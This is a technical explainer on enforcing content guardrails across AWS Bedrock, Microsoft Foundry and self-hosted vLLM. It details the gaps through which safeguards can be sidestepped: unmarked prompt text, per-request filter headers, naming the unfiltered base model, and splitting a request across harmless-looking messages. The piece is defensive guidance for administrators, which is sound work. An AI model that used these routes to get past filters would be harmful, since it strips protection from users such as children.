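In March 2025, AWS announced that administrators can write an access rule naming a required guardrail, and that Bedrock will reject any call that doesn't match (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). Within two days, an engineer at the Japanese consultancy Classmethod tested the feature by sending three requests from an account under such a rule (たかくに (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock のモデル実行に Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の利用を強制する IAM 条件キーが登場しました*). Bedrock rejected the request without a guardrail, answered the one with the required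 guardrail, and returned the standard refusal to the third, which contained a word the guardrail banned. The three calls show that the feature works as described, but not that it covers every route to a model.

The rule breaks Bedrock's more complex services, such as its agents, which make several model calls on the caller's behalf. Some of those calls carry no guardrail, so Bedrock rejects them. AWS recommends separate permissions for these services. Its *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* gives an example that lets a program use a single approved agent but not call any model directly. The agent's settings then determine the guardrail, so the administrator must also restrict who can edit the agent.

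The same guide includes an organisation-wide rule that rejects direct model calls with no guardrail. The rule accepts any guardrail so that teams with different needs can share it. A team could therefore satisfy it with a guardrail that blocks almost nothing, unless a stricter rule in the team's own account requires a specific one.

### Enforcement from a central account

An access rule requires callers to name the guardrail, so every team has to add it to its software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature, released that April, that lets an administrator select the guardrail once in the organisation's management account. Bedrock then applies it automatically to model calls from all the accounts the administrator has chosen.

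The table compares what happens to a direct model call under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Request names no guardrail | Request names a different guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's choice | Runs without one | Runs with the one named |
| Access rule requiring any guardrail | Rejected | Runs with the one named |
| Access rule requiring a specific guardrail | Rejected | Rejected |
| Central enforcement | Runs with the central guardrail | Runs with both |

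Organisations, individual accounts and requests can each supply a guardrail, and Bedrock combines them:

active rules = organisation's rules + account's rules + request's rules

If two guardrails set the same control differently, the stricter setting applies. Suppose a publisher's central guardrail forbids medical advice, and the team behind a children's app names a guardrail that forbids violent stories. Both rules apply to the app. The team can tighten the policy for its own product but cannot remove the ban on medical advice.

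Central enforcement ensures that the guardrail runs but does not make its filters more accurate. AWS advertises that the filters block up to 88% of harmful content.

### What enforcement can leave unchecked

Bedrock lets callers mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check. This saves processing when a prompt contains long passages that the company has already reviewed. But under the 2025 access rule, a caller could bypass the check by leaving harmful text unmarked. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* lists this as a known limitation. The guardrail still checks the whole answer, so the gap matters most for rules about what people may send to a model, such as a ban on customers' personal data.

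With central enforcement, the administrator decides whether callers' marks count. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* sets out the two modes, which the administrator can choose separately for the system prompt and the conversation:

| Mode | System prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (the default) | Checks everything | Checks everything |
| Selective, with marks | Checks only the marked parts | Checks only the marked parts |
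| Selective, without marks | Checks nothing | Checks everything |

Selective mode is therefore safe only if the administrator trusts the callers. It is also easy to turn on by accident. An early version of the instructions, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), tells administrators to ignore callers' marks if they want to prevent evasion, but the sample policy directly below that advice accepts the marks. An administrator who copied the sample unchanged would get selective mode, the weaker setting.

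Enforcement can also miss whole groups of requests. The administrator has to set it up separately for each region and can exempt particular models. A model on both the list of covered models and the list of exempt ones is exempt. Exemptions are useful for models that guardrails do not support, such as text-embedding models, because enforcing a guardrail on them causes an error. But if someone exempts a chat model, its users get no central policy.

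By contrast, an incorrect or malformed guardrail ID makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. This is safer because no request gets an unfiltered answer, but one typo can take down all of a company's products that use Bedrock. AWS therefore recommends starting with a few accounts, watching for alerts about invalid policies, and checking which policy is in force after each change. That last check would also catch a valid ID that belongs to the wrong guardrail, which might not cause an error.

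### Microsoft's content filters

Microsoft's model platform, Foundry, starts from the other direction, with filters on by default for most models. They sort violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm into four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes what customers may change:

| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
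| Low threshold | Low, medium and high severity | Any customer |
| Medium threshold (the default) | Medium and high severity | Any customer |
| High threshold | High severity only | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but it labels the content | Approved customers |
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers |

Only "managed customers" can apply for approval, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. But no customer needs approval to turn off the filter that detects jailbreak attempts.

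The threshold names are easy to misread because a high threshold blocks less. In its newer guide, Microsoft itself labels the high setting "most restrictive", although it defines the setting as flagging only the most severe content. A deployer who picked "high" to protect children would get the weakest filter available without approval.

A request can name its own filter configuration. In its current documentation, Microsoft describes an optional header, a labelled line sent with the request, that replaces the filter settings of the deployment for that one call. ("Deployment" here means a particular copy of a model that a customer has set up.) The rule is

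active rules = request's rules if it names any, otherwise the deployment's rules

Suppose a company has a strict configuration for a homework helper and a looser one for a crime-writing tool. On Bedrock, with the strict configuration enforced centrally, a request that named the looser one would be subject to both, whereas on Foundry it would be subject only to the looser one.

Creating a configuration requires an owner's role, but Microsoft lists no special role for selecting an existing one by name, and its example uses an ordinary API key. The caller cannot invent a configuration, because an unknown name produces an error. The header also cannot turn off the main harm filters for a customer without approval, because nobody at that customer could have created a configuration that does so. Its effect therefore depends on the loosest configuration an owner has made available to the caller.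 A company can limit the risk by keeping looser configurations in a separate Foundry resource with separate keys.

The header is also an unreliable way to make a policy stricter, because it does not work for chats that include images, which get the default filter. A deployer who relied on it to protect younger users would lose the extra protection whenever one of them uploaded a picture.

Similarly, if an agent has its own guardrail, it completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent's guardrail checks only the user's message and the final answer, so Foundry doesn't check what the agent sends to its tools or what they return. Later tightening the model's guardrail does not change the agent's.

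In a chat, Foundry's input filters check only the latest user message for the four kinds of harm, while the model receives the whole conversation. A user may therefore get a request past the input check by spreading it over several harmless-looking messages. The output filter can still catch the answer.

### Choosing an adapter in vLLM

Companies that run open models have to build more of this protection themselves. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, requests select adapters by name, and the server lists the base model alongside the adapters and serves both at the same time. A caller who names the base model therefore avoids any refusals that a policy adapter adds.

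A company with only one policy can merge the adapter into the model's weights before starting the server, so that no unprotected version is available. The company can then no longer switch policies by request.

vLLM can choose an adapter automatically in one situation. An operator can assign adapters to kinds of media, so that a request with audio gets the audio adapter. But the server allows only one adapter per prompt. If a request includes two kinds of media that each have an assigned adapter, vLLM applies neither. That is a reasonable choice for adapters that improve speech recognition, but an operator who used this feature for safety policies would leave some requests with no policy at all.

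Clients cannot load new adapters unless the operator has turned on two separate settings. Operators who do so should let only trusted administrators use the loading functions, according to vLLM's *Security*. Two related features call for extra caution:

- With an optional plugin, the server responds to an unfamiliar adapter name by looking for a matching adapter and loading it. An ordinary request can then bring in new weights. The plugin searches only places that the operator has chosen, but vLLM's developers still describe downloading adapters this way as insecure.
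- An administrator can replace an adapter with a new one under the same name. Requests that name the old policy then get the new one without any visible change.

An API key does not solve this, because once adapter loading is enabled, a client can use the same key to request answers and to load or remove adapters. Some of vLLM's other functions work without a key, including another way to run the model and, on some servers, a way to update its weights. The developers therefore recommend placing vLLM behind a gateway, a separate server that passes on only approved kinds of request and adds its own authentication and logging.

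### Choosing the policy on the server

The gateway can also choose the policy. Suppose a homework helper and a crime-writing tool share one vLLM server, with an adapter for each. Each product has its own credential, and the gateway keeps a table that matches credentials to adapters. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the credential, discards any adapter name in the request, and inserts the one from its table. If a programmer mistakenly puts the crime-writing adapter's name in the homework helper's requests, children still get the homework helper's policy.

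If different end users of one product need different policies, the product's server has to identify them too. It should take a user's age or profession from a verified account, not from a form field that the user can edit.

The gateway also needs a rule for requests with no entry in the table. It can reject them, as Bedrock does under an access rule, or apply the strictest policy, much as OpenAI's Daybreak applies the standard safeguards to requests that omit its setting. Rejection makes a missing entry obvious. Applying the strictest policy keeps the product running but may hide the mistake for months. If the gateway sent these requests to the base model instead, any missing entry would let requests bypass the policy.

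A gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it, so the operator has to block other routes to the model. New routes appear as platforms grow, and AWS advises customers whose access rules list forbidden actions to review those rules whenever it adds a new way to call models. Agents add more routes because they call tools as well as models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes running the guardrail at a gateway outside the agent's code and logging every check. An error in the agent's code then cannot switch off the check for traffic that uses the gateway.

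The people who build a product should not be able to change its policy without anyone noticing. On Bedrock, the central administrator enforces a numbered version of a guardrail, which the organisation's other accounts cannot edit. If someone replaced a self-hosted adapter with another of the same name, the file digests that Red Hat recommends would reveal the change.

Operators can use logs to check whether these settings work in practice. A useful log entry records who made the request, which policy and version applied, and what the filters decided. Operators can then search for answers sent with no policy attached. Bedrock can record prompts and answers, but customers have to turn this on. The records contain users' unfiltered text, including any personal information the guardrail later removed. AWS therefore recommends encrypting them and giving most reviewers only a redacted version.
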